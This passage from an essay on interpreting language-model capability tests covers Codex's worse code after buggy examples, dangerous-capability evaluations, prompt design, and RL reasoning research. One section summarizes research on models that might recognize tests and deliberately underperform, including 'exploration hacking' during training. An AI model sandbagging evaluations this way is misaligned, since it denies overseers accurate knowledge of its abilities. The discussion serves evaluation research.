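- The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" includes latent ability. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or by directly editing its internals. The technique must bring out an existing ability rather than add a new one, but the definition includes no general rule for telling these apart. A model also counts as capable of one task if it succeeds at another that requires it. A model that meets none of these conditions is merely incompetent.

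For the experiment, they used 158 programming problems, each with a description and a set of tests for the finished program. They took 30 of the problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each one, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Then they gave Codex all 158 problems with different material in front:

- three other problems with correct solutions
- three other problems with subtly buggy solutions
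- nothing

Some of the prompts also told Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. The temperature was 0.2, so random sampling had fairly little effect.

Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider for larger models, which Chen and colleagues found worrying because it suggested that the problem would grow as models improved. Some of the widening is to be expected, though, because a small model that solves hardly any problems after correct examples can't do much worse after buggy ones.

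This is much better evidence than the Hawking interviews. The model and the problems stayed the same, and neither set of examples contained the answer, so Codex's results with the correct examples show that it could write better code than it did with the buggy ones. The second half of the definition has less support. The researchers didn't test whether Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. They assumed that someone could easily fine-tune it to notice the instruction.

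They also considered a rival explanation, that the buggy examples were so unusual that they simply confused Codex. They thought this unlikely because the public code in its training contained plenty of similar mistakes. A later experiment, reported in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), makes confusion look more plausible, at least for other models. The researchers gave four models a half-written function and asked them to finish it. In some cases they had changed the existing half so that an obvious continuation would produce a bug. These are the shares of problems that the models solved on the first attempt:

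| Set of problems | Normal half-written code | Half-written code with a potential bug | No code, only the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| buggy-HumanEval | 41.1–54.9% | 0.5–3.1% | 3.9–9.3% |
| buggy-FixEval | 24.1–37.8% | 1.2–4.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

The models did worse when given a flawed start than when given no start at all. The researchers suspected that the models either overlooked the small changes or couldn't find a way around them, since good code rarely contains such workarounds. Either would be a real inability. But the task was harder than OpenAI's, because these models had to make a broken function work, whereas Codex could have ignored the broken functions in its prompt and written a new one. The later results are a reason to be careful about saying that a model "chooses" to write bad code, but they don't refute the earlier ones.

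The Codex paper's discussion of alignment starts from Christiano's definition and lists prompt engineering first among the ways to show that a model has an ability. OpenAI's staff knew about the prompt programmers' work, since Nick Cammarata had written the first "yo be real" prompt at OpenAI in 2020. Some of the idea probably came from the prompt programmers, but the paper's argument does not depend on their work.

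### Testing for dangerous abilities

The lower-bound reading of test scores mattered more once researchers began testing for abilities they hoped a model didn't have. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that companies test their most advanced models for skills such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and copying themselves to other computers. Its 21 authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano was one of them, as was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been experimenting with GPT-3 on the forums in 2020.

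Their list of requirements for good tests includes bringing out latent abilities, for example by prompt engineering or fine-tuning. It also includes testing a model both with and without extra tools, and having people deliberately search for cases where it does something worrying. A test that just asks a model questions and records the answers would meet none of these requirements.

Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model has but the research community doesn't know about. Their example is step-by-step prompting. They write that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers demonstrated that such prompting could greatly improve its performance. They cite the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues and don't mention the AI Dungeon players.

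The omission is unfair to the players, and it also makes the example less alarming than it should be. Anonymous gamers had been posting about the ability in public long before academics measured it, but in the safety researchers' version it goes undiscovered until researchers find it. If the ability had been dangerous, the people responsible for the model could have been among the last to know.

Shevlane and colleagues warn that testers should be careful about publishing prompts or sets of training examples that bring out a dangerous ability in one model, because they might do the same in similar models. The prompt programmers shared everything they found, which was harmless for discoveries such as how to get GPT-3 to add.

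### When the model might be trying to fail

In 2020, when GPT-3 failed at a task it could do, people usually blamed a bad prompt or said that GPT-3 was imitating someone ignorant. Neither explanation required GPT-3 to be failing on purpose. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger (2023) considered future models that might recognize a test and deliberately fail it to seem less capable than they are.

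Hubinger distinguishes a capabilities evaluation, which tests whether a model could do something if it tried, from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it would try. Different kinds of test then depend on different assumptions:

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | Gives the model the task and records what it does | The model isn't gaming the test |
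| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model whenever it succeeds, then tests it | The model isn't avoiding success during training |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Trains the model on one random part of a set of solved tasks and tests it on the rest | The model can't manipulate how training changes it |
| Understanding-based | Checks how well people understand what happens inside the model | Unknown |

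Prompting alone is the weakest way to reveal a hidden ability. Wrong answers aren't penalized, so a model with the goal of looking harmless can answer badly. Reinforcement learning is better because it rewards the model for doing well. But if the model never does the task properly during training, there is nothing to reward and the ability stays hidden. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. Testers can reduce the problem by first training the model on human examples, even fairly weak ones.

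Training directly on solved examples avoids exploration hacking, since the model's own outputs don't determine what it is trained on. To test for knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, a company could write many multiple-choice questions, train the model on a random half and test it on the other half. A model could resist this only by thinking in ways that interfere with its own training, which Hubinger expects to be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

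Gwern had also recommended fine-tuning, though Hubinger doesn't mention Gwern. Gwern wanted to spare testers the search for good prompts, whereas for Hubinger the main advantage of fine-tuning is that a model can't easily game it. Testers who doubt that models will ever deceive them still have Gwern's reason to fine-tune.

### Whether a null result can reassure anyone

If a failed test sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, testing can reveal a danger but can never rule one out. Testers who get a model to design a weapon know that it has a dangerous ability, but testers who fail can conclude only that they haven't found the ability yet.

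Some people in the field thought the tests could make things worse. *Improving the safety of AI evals* warns that a company might take fewer precautions with a model once an outside organization has certified it. Companies also have a reason to prefer quick, undemanding tests, which are the most likely to miss something. Shevlane and colleagues accept much of this. They list excessive trust in tests among the limitations of their own proposal and say testing is necessary but not sufficient.

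They also raise a problem that better prompts wouldn't solve. People might later use a released model with tools that didn't exist when the company tested it. Even if testers had found everything the model could do on the day of its release, people might be able to do more with it a year later.

Null results can still be informative. One failure with a bad prompt is almost no evidence that a model lacks an ability. But if Hubinger is right that models can't resist fine-tuning, then failure after a serious attempt to fine-tune the ability into the model, using suitable examples, is good evidence that the model can't do the task. Hubinger's sketch of a safety policy depends on this, because it would let a company train its next model if tests indicated that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A company that took the sampling claim literally could never draw that conclusion.

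## Does a good prompt reveal an ability or supply it?

Gwern's claim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge is less safe than it sounds. People often got the right answer from GPT-3 only after rewriting the prompt, and they usually knew what the answer should be while they were rewriting it. A success may therefore show either what GPT-3 had learned in training or what the prompter put in. Both happened, and the experiments differ a lot in how well they rule out the prompter's contribution.

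### Translating French without examples

Translation is the best case for thinking that prompts reveal abilities. Reynolds and McDonell repeated OpenAI's French-to-English test on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller models in the API, with two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt put the label "French:" before the French sentence and the label "English:" on the next line. The other prompt introduced a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They also reran OpenAI's format, with at most ten solved examples because of limits in the API. These are the BLEU scores:

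| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the simple colon prompt, which has two labels and no examples, beat OpenAI's format with ten examples by more than five points. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by a tenth of a point. On Babbage, the colon prompt lost to OpenAI's ten-example format, 23.5 to 25.1, although the translator prompt beat both. Reynolds and McDonell present the colon prompt as the winner without mentioning that it won on only one of the two models.

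Their claim also looks weaker against OpenAI's published scores. Their zero-shot prompts beat their own few-shot baseline, but OpenAI had reported 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples for the two models they took to be Babbage and Curie, higher than any zero-shot score in the table. Their rerun of the few-shot test seems to have gone badly in general, since it scored lower with ten examples than OpenAI had reported with one (31.6 and 31.4). Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings they didn't know about.

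OpenAI hadn't said how big Babbage and Curie were, so Reynolds and McDonell assumed 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI estimated the sizes by running the API models on four of the datasets in OpenAI's paper and comparing the scores with the published ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, Babbage scored 54.5%. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model had scored 54.7% and its 6.7-billion-parameter model 67.4%. Results on the other tests were consistent with this, so Babbage probably had about 1.3 billion parameters and Curie about 6.7 billion, though EleutherAI calls the evidence suggestive, not ironclad.

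Brown and colleagues list translation scores for every size, so the comparison is easy to redo:

| Size of model | No examples | 1 example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 15.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | 22.4 | 31.4 | 38.3 |

If EleutherAI is right, Curie's 33.3 should be compared with 36.4 instead of 38.3, and the gap between no examples and 64 examples shrinks from 5 points to about 3. For Babbage, the gap between the translator prompt and 64 examples shrinks from about 10 points to 6. The correction would help Reynolds and McDonell's case, because it means they had been comparing their prompts with larger models than they were using. It wouldn't affect comparisons within their own table, where each column is a single model.

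Babbage's score of 15.9 with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt fits the smaller sizes badly, because OpenAI had reported only 3.6 for its 1.3-billion-parameter model. But OpenAI's zero-shot scores are erratic. Its 2.7-billion-parameter model got 21.2, well above the 6.7-billion model's 15.5 and almost level with the full-sized GPT-3's 21.9. The scores probably depend heavily on how often each model treated the prompt as a translation task, since larger models surely don't know less French.

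Reynolds and McDonell saw that with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the models often continued with another French sentence, or printed blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. A translation score counts these outputs as terrible translations, even though the model didn't try to translate. As a rough illustration, if Curie scored 33.3 whenever it tried and zero when it didn't, an overall score of 18.7 would mean that it tried about 56% of the time. Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting scores with and without these failures, and predicted that removing them would bring the scores with no examples and with 64 much closer together. They didn't do this themselves, though it would have been the best test of their theory.

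### Finding a task or learning it

The theory is that solved examples mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned. The rival view, suggested by the title of OpenAI's paper, is that GPT-3 learns the task from the examples as it reads them. This is hard to believe for translation, because 64 pairs of sentences don't contain enough French to learn the language from. The labels "French:" and "English:" contain no French at all, and wouldn't help someone who had never studied it. With the same two labels, one model scored 23.5 and the other 33.3, a difference that must come from the models.

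Adding a single example to the simple colon prompt lowered its score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the models processed the example as an earlier part of a continuous story, so some of its content appeared in the next translation. Ten examples on unrelated subjects make it much clearer that each pair is separate.

But translation is about the most favorable task they could have picked. They tested only one task because they were short of time and money, and they say, without giving figures, that most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts improved in the same way. For some of the word puzzles in OpenAI's paper, it is less obvious that a prompt only helps GPT-3 find a skill it already had. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to "unscramble the letters into a word" without saying how they had scrambled them. In one puzzle they put a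 punctuation mark or space after each letter, as in "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l". GPT-3 got 8.3% of these right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. In another puzzle they wrote the word backwards, and GPT-3 got 0.09% right with no examples and 0.44% with 100.

The first puzzle fits either theory, since the examples might have shown GPT-3 that the task was a familiar kind of cleanup or taught it a new rule. The second shows a limit to how much a prompt can supply, because a hundred examples of reversed words, which would be plenty for a child, barely helped GPT-3.

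Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, devised a cleverer test of the theories. If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, giving those examples wrong answers should ruin its performance. They took 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, put 16 solved examples in each prompt, and then replaced the answers with random ones from the same set of options, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, including the original GPT-3, which they ran on only six of the datasets because of the cost.

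Accuracy usually fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Follow-up tests on two smaller models used examples whose answers were all wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct examples. In the fourth, accuracy dropped by nearly 10%, but the wrong examples were still better than none.

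Min and colleagues changed one feature of the examples at a time to find out what the examples were doing. Replacing the questions with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the model had to produce the label itself, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. When the examples no longer paired questions with answers, the models did about as badly as with no examples. A wrongly labelled film review still shows that the input will be a film review, that the answer will be "positive" or "negative", and that one follows the other. The model could evidently already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

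This is good support for Reynolds and McDonell. Min and colleagues cite them in agreement but don't think examples are unnecessary, because they consider examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do. They also concede that one smaller model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases, that other researchers found reversing the labels did substantial damage, and that artificial tasks may depend more on correct answers. The last exception makes sense, because a model can ignore a wrong label if it has already learned from internet text which words are positive, but it can learn a rule the tester invented only from the examples.

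### When the prompter does the work

In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson's dialogue about adding up a list used leading questions that contained much of the procedure GPT-3 was supposed to suggest. GPT-3 agreed that it should split off the item at position zero, but it had agreed just as readily to take an item from an empty list, which is impossible.

If a model agrees with right and wrong suggestions in nearly the same words, its agreement is no evidence of the ability. A correct answer that the model has to produce itself is some evidence, as when it correctly removed the first item from a new list.

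A reader of the post worried that the most widely shared transcripts would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much work the human had done. The reader thought this was happening only a little in Robertson's case. That seems about right for the arithmetic, but it seems to underestimate the human's part in designing the procedure.

The same problem arose in the early 1900s, when a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He turned out to be reacting to small movements by people who knew the answer, and he failed when the questioner didn't know it. Robertson could have tried a similar test by choosing an interviewer who didn't know how to add up a list recursively.

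A prompt can also supply an answer without looking like a hint. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) had a program search for a few tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They used three open models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. With ten tokens or fewer, the program could make the passage's real next token the most likely more than 97% of the time. It could do the same for any token the model had originally ranked in its top 75 at least 85% of the time, and sometimes even for tokens ranked among the least likely.

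This is a serious problem for the literal version of Gwern's test, which is whether any prompt works. If the answer is one token long, some prompt will probably produce it, and another will probably produce a wrong answer. When a program is given the answer and searches for a prompt that produces it, success shows only that the program can steer the model. The simple colon prompt is different because Reynolds and McDonell used the same two labels for every sentence in a large test.

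Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers who claimed to need only a few examples had often used many more to choose the prompt. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had tried different phrasings on questions whose answers they could check. Perez and colleagues called this practice tuned few-shot learning and asked how well models did without it.

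The researchers tested nine models, four of them versions of GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where people were born. Each kind had about twelve possible prompt wordings, and the researchers chose among them using only five solved examples. In one method, they put four examples in the prompt, tested the wording on the fifth, and rotated until each example had served as the test. In the other, they scored how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it.

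Neither method worked well. The wordings they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, the first method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. About one time in twenty, it picked a wording 40% worse than average. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could do with a few examples.

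They are right about the user who has only five examples, and their result supports Marcus and Davis's complaint that nobody knows in advance which wording to trust. But the model's knowledge of birthplaces must have come from training, not from the labelled data, which helped the researchers find it. Choosing one of twelve wordings conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, which is less than the answers to two four-option questions and far too little to tell a model where hundreds of people were born.

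A similar calculation shows when a search for prompts becomes dangerous. Suppose that a model is only guessing, and that a tester tries N prompts on the same m yes-or-no questions. Then:

P(at least one prompt gets every question right) ≤ N / 2ᵐ

With 12 prompts and 20 questions, the chance that any prompt gets every answer right by luck is at most about 1 in 87,000. But there are around 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and 2ᵐ doesn't reach that number until m, the number of questions, is 157. If a program could search all those prompts, even a hundred questions would give no protection against a lucky one. People writing prompts by hand try perhaps dozens, so luck is unlikely to mislead most of them on a long test. The risk is much greater on a test of one question, which is how many of the famous GPT-3 demonstrations worked.

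### What a success has to look like

Redrawing answers is an even easier way to get a false success. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly on each try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Someone who guesses at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. In twenty guesses, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A tester who stops at the first right answer and posts it will therefore make a model that is only guessing appear to know the answer to almost any such question. If the tester scores all twenty answers instead, a model that is guessing will get about five right, and a model that knows the answer will get most of them right.

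Each of these ways to go wrong suggests a condition that a success should meet before it counts as evidence of an ability:

1. The tester fixes the prompt before the test. This rules out searching for words that happen to produce the right answers.
2. The questions are new. If the tester used some questions to improve the prompt, the final score has to come from others.
3. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, including in the form of a leading question.
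4. The tester scores every sample, with no redraws except by a rule that ignores whether the answer is right.

The fourth condition allows best-of ranking, because the software ranks answers by the model's own probabilities. It also allows testers to redraw blank replies if they report how many there were.

Few experiments from 2020 and 2021 meet all four. Robertson's dialogue is a demonstration and wasn't really meant to. The two-step run on Word in Context scored all 638 questions and had GPT-3 write the synonyms itself, but the programmer had probably adjusted the prompt on those same questions. Choosing the best of several versions could have added a few points to the 69.3% score, but not the 19 that separate it from guessing, because the standard error with 638 questions is only about 1.8 points. The forum user rictic used a better procedure in 2022, tossing a coin for each question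 and reporting the first and only attempt, but the test was small and the model was newer.

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because a prompt can contain a method without containing an answer. One of the people who got GPT-3 to work on parity had to explain how to count the 1s first. A reasonable test is whether the prompt would help a person who couldn't do the task. "Let's think step by step" wouldn't help anyone who didn't know arithmetic, so a model that improves with it could already do the sums. The explanation of parity would help someone who had never heard of parity, so GPT-3's success shows that it could follow a simple procedure, but not that it had the procedure before the prompt.

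### One ability or several?

Even a success that meets every condition may occur with only one wording of the prompt. The best example is janus's sorting experiment, where GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task and 76% of the time with a prompt written like Python documentation. The documentation didn't explain how to sort, so janus argued that GPT-3 couldn't have learned to sort from the prompt.

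janus didn't conclude that GPT-3 had a single sorting skill hidden inside it. janus wondered whether the plain wording led to a different and worse method or to a damaged version of the same one, and was keen to know the answer. janus also saw no sign of a central store of abilities that every prompt could draw on. Some of the characters GPT-3 played lacked knowledge that would have made them more convincing, while other characters had it.

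Nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was blending partly memorized programming tutorials, and took this unreliability as the main evidence. GPT-3 gets English grammar right whatever the subject, so it has probably learned grammar as a general rule. A model that sorts well under only some wordings probably has not learned a general rule for sorting, or that a list can be any length and contain anything that has an order.

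Results for each list could show which of these accounts is right. If GPT-3 had one good sorting method and plain English prompts only sometimes triggered it, its failures should be spread fairly evenly over the lists. If it was blending tutorials, it should do well on lists like those in tutorials and badly on longer lists or lists with unusual numbers, however the prompt was worded.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment suggests that the effect of wording was temporary. It used davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2023 to replace the original GPT-3. This model sorted five numbers almost perfectly with every prompt. It sorted ten numbers correctly about 60% of the time with either the plain description or the Python one. Solved examples seemed to hurt, since with 32 of them its success rate fell to about 25%. On Mixtral, a newer open model, the wording made no clear difference at any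 list length.

GPT-3 could usually sort five numbers when the prompt resembled Python documentation, but usually couldn't when someone just asked. Saying only that it could or couldn't sort is therefore too simple, and anyone deciding whether to rely on it for sorting needs both facts. A later model did equally well with both wordings, so it seems fair to describe that model's sorting as one ability.

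### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Researchers now debate a similar question about training. Companies make reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and the training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. The resulting model is far better at mathematics than the base model. The training may have added new reasoning abilities, or it may have brought out existing ones, as a very good prompt might. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several papers on the question.

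In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. They let base models and their trained versions try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, often in the hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. The researchers concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model choose good solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some others in the process.

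Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), while the trained model still can't solve the second.

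Many of the correct answers found in a hundred attempts could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by including programming problems, where guessing almost never works, and by reading some of the working behind the base models' rare successes on mathematics. Another weakness of their measure is that somebody has to recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. The result therefore shows that the base models' output included good solutions, but not that the models could tell them from bad ones.

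Karan and Du (2025) avoid this weakness in *Reasoning with Sampling*, so their result is stronger evidence that the ability was already there. They did not train the base model further and changed only how they sampled from it. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, which favors answers that already have a high probability under the model. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.36 and the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 0.15, so the odds between them are 2.4 to 1. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the odds about 33 to 1.

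Nobody can list every possible answer, so the software starts with one and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, using the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, single answers produced this way were nearly as good as those from models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method takes a good deal of extra computing but doesn't use the correct answer. Gwern's best-of ranking from 2020 was a cruder version of the same idea.

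In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model's results on school mathematics while adjusting only thirteen numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, barely more than the 24 characters of "Let's think step by step". That is too little space to hold a course in mathematics, so the thirteen numbers must be switching on something that the model's billions of other parameters already contain, which is what prompt programmers believed their phrases did.

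Training can still supply something. In a base model, Ward and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity connected with backtracking, where a model detects a mistake and starts again. Amplifying this pattern made a trained reasoning model backtrack more, but it didn't make the base model do so. The base model already had part of what backtracking requires, and training taught it to use that part, so neither "reveal" nor "supply" describes the change well.

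Longer training may also supply new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported that after unusually long reinforcement learning, a model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. This is the best evidence for this, but it has the weakness that Gwern pointed out in 2020. A base model that fails every attempt might still be able to solve the problem. If its true success rate were 1%, it would fail 256 attempts in a row about 8% of the time.

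## Can failure ever count against an ability?

Strictly speaking, neither 256 failed attempts nor any larger number can show that a model is unable to solve a problem, because nobody can try every possible prompt. But people often draw negative conclusions without an exhaustive search. Someone who has searched their flat for their keys can reasonably decide that the keys are somewhere else, even without looking everywhere in it. How sure they should be depends on how likely the search was to find the keys if they were there. Likewise, how strongly failed prompts count against an ability depends on how likely those prompts were to reveal it if the model had it.

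### How much a failure is worth

Suppose that a tester starts with even odds that a model has some ability. If the model has it, each reasonable prompt brings it out with probability q. If the model lacks it, every prompt fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after n failures is

(1 − q)ⁿ / ((1 − q)ⁿ + 1)

| Chance that a prompt works on an able model (q) | After 1 failure | After 10 failures | After 50 failures |
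|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% | Under one in a trillion |

Even one failure should slightly lower the tester's confidence that the model has the ability. Sampling can show that an ability is very likely absent, though it can't prove it.

Much of the disagreement between Gwern and the critics is about the size of q, the chance that a model with the ability passes the test. Gwern thought that a hastily written prompt often fails on a model that has the ability, which makes q small. Marcus and Davis thought that anything that understood drinks would almost always know that grape juice is harmless. If q is 95%, a single failure lowers the tester's estimate that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%.

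Testers rarely know q, the chance that a model with the ability will show it in a single attempt, and this limits what they can conclude from failures. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the model has the ability and q is 50%, a 25% chance that it has the ability and q is only 1%, and a 50% chance that it lacks the ability. Ten failures would lower the probability of the first case to 0.03% but raise that of the second to 31%, so they would almost rule out an ability that is easy to bring out, but not one that is hard to bring out.

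A run of failures also puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no successes in 100 tries can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. For the base model that failed 256 times, the limit is about 1.2%. A model with that rate would still produce at least one success in another 256 tries about 95% of the time, which is enough for someone who can check answers automatically. The limit applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used.

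### Prompts that fail together

The formula above assumes that prompts fail independently, and they usually don't. For example, Brown and colleagues' phrasings for the Word in Context test all did badly, but presumably none let GPT-3 write a synonym first, as the much more successful two-step prompt did.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that all of a tester's prompts share a flaw that would defeat even an able model. Otherwise, each prompt works on an able model half the time. The probability that an able model fails n times is then

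0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ

The tester's belief in the ability starts at 50% and falls to 39% after one failure and 23% after ten. After a thousand failures it is still 23%, because the tester can't learn from more prompts of the same kind whether they share a flaw. With independent prompts, it would have fallen to 0.1% after ten failures.

Failure on ten prompts that differ in important ways is therefore stronger evidence against an ability than failure on a hundred paraphrases. A tester could use Gwern's four causes of false failure to decide what to vary. For example, they could try one prompt with room for working and one without, write the numbers with and without commas, and change the sampling settings. If every prompt still fails, a shared flaw is a much less likely explanation.

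### What GPT-3's probabilities showed about parity

Token probabilities can show whether a model that answered wrongly was still leaning towards the right answer. A tester who sees only sampled answers to yes-or-no questions would need about 2,500 questions to tell a model that is right 52% of the time from one that is guessing, because the standard error with that many questions is one percentage point, half the gap between 52% and chance. A tester who can read the probabilities might spot a consistent lean after a few dozen questions.

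When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), its probabilities stayed at about 50:50 however many solved examples he added. An answer in the forum thread *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, which appears to be Gwern's own account of the test, mentions putting spaces between the digits. The spacing makes token encoding a less likely explanation for the failure.

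Parity is an unforgiving task, though, because misreading one digit reverses the answer. If a model reads each digit correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent, it gets the parity of n digits right with probability

(1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ) / 2

A model that reads each binary digit correctly 90% of the time would get the parity right about 82% of the time on two digits but only 53% on twelve. Accuracy near 50% on long strings could therefore hide a fair amount of skill at reading digits. Separate results for short strings would settle this.

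The forum answer also says that GPT-3 usually just copied the previous line, which suggests that it wasn't attempting parity at all. The answer proposes writing out the steps for each example, which it calls "somewhat cheating". Someone who tried parity in steps got decent results after explaining the method to GPT-3. So the probabilities are good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't pick up parity from solved examples and answer immediately, but they aren't evidence about what it could do when it wrote out the steps.

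### What a proof can rule out

When a model has to answer immediately, a mathematical proof can sometimes show that no prompt will work, which testing can't do. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) compares transformers with circuits, which are arrangements of simple logic gates. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, stores its numbers to a fixed number of bits and has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a reasonable number of gates and a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer.

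Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰, so no transformer of this kind can compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings in one pass. No prompt can get around this, because a prompt is just more input, and fixing part of a circuit's input leaves a circuit of the same kind.

The result concerns what happens as strings get longer while the network stays the same, so it doesn't rule out GPT-3 handling twelve binary digits. There are only 4,096 such strings, and a network with 175 billion parameters could in principle memorize them all. The result also depends on the number of bits of precision. Earlier results made looser assumptions about precision and gave a larger class, TC⁰, which adds gates that take a majority vote. Parity is in TC⁰, so those results don't rule out computing it.

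Proofs like these are easy to overstate. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes transformers as provably unable to compute parity "regardless of scale", citing a 2020 proof by Hahn. According to the same paper, Hahn proved this for hard attention, a simplified version of how transformers select which parts of the text to use. He extended the proof to ordinary attention only under assumptions about how smoothly the network behaves.

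Written steps let the restricted transformer from the 2024 paper solve more problems. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Parity needs only a running tally, so the number of gates grows in proportion to the length of the string. With unlimited steps, transformers can carry out any computation, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The same survey notes that essentially all known results for immediate answers keep transformers within TC⁰. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that many step-by-step problems lie outside this class. The claim that one pass isn't enough for those problems often rests on this belief.

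These theorems are about what a network could do with the right weights, which training may not find. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) cites earlier proofs that parity is hard to learn unless training breaks it into smaller tasks. A proof can therefore show, under stated conditions, that a model lacks an ability, but a proof that transformers can do something doesn't show that GPT-3 can.

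Even without proof, the pattern of failures can be evidence against an ability. OpenAI gave its programming model Codex tasks that chained simple operations on text. Codex's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation. At a factor of 2.5, five extra operations cut the rate about 98-fold. A badly worded prompt should hurt short chains as well, so this pattern suggests a weakness in the model, though it doesn't show which one. The model may have had too little computation for each token, or its small errors may have multiplied, as in Gwern's toy model.

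### Fine-tuning as a test of absence

To test whether a mouse can learn a maze, animal researchers put food at the end. nostalgebraist argued in 2021 that prompting GPT-3 is nothing like this, because GPT-3 gains nothing by giving the right answer. Fine-tuning is more like the maze, since it rewards the model directly for doing the task. nostalgebraist called this "ecological evaluation" and found it strange that the people most interested in large models mostly relied on prompts.

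Fine-tuning changes the model, so it could add the ability it is supposed to detect. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because adjusting only the network's bias terms gives most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and those adjustments mainly strengthen or weaken existing patterns. The concern hardly matters for a negative result, because a failure means that fine-tuning neither brought the ability out nor taught it.

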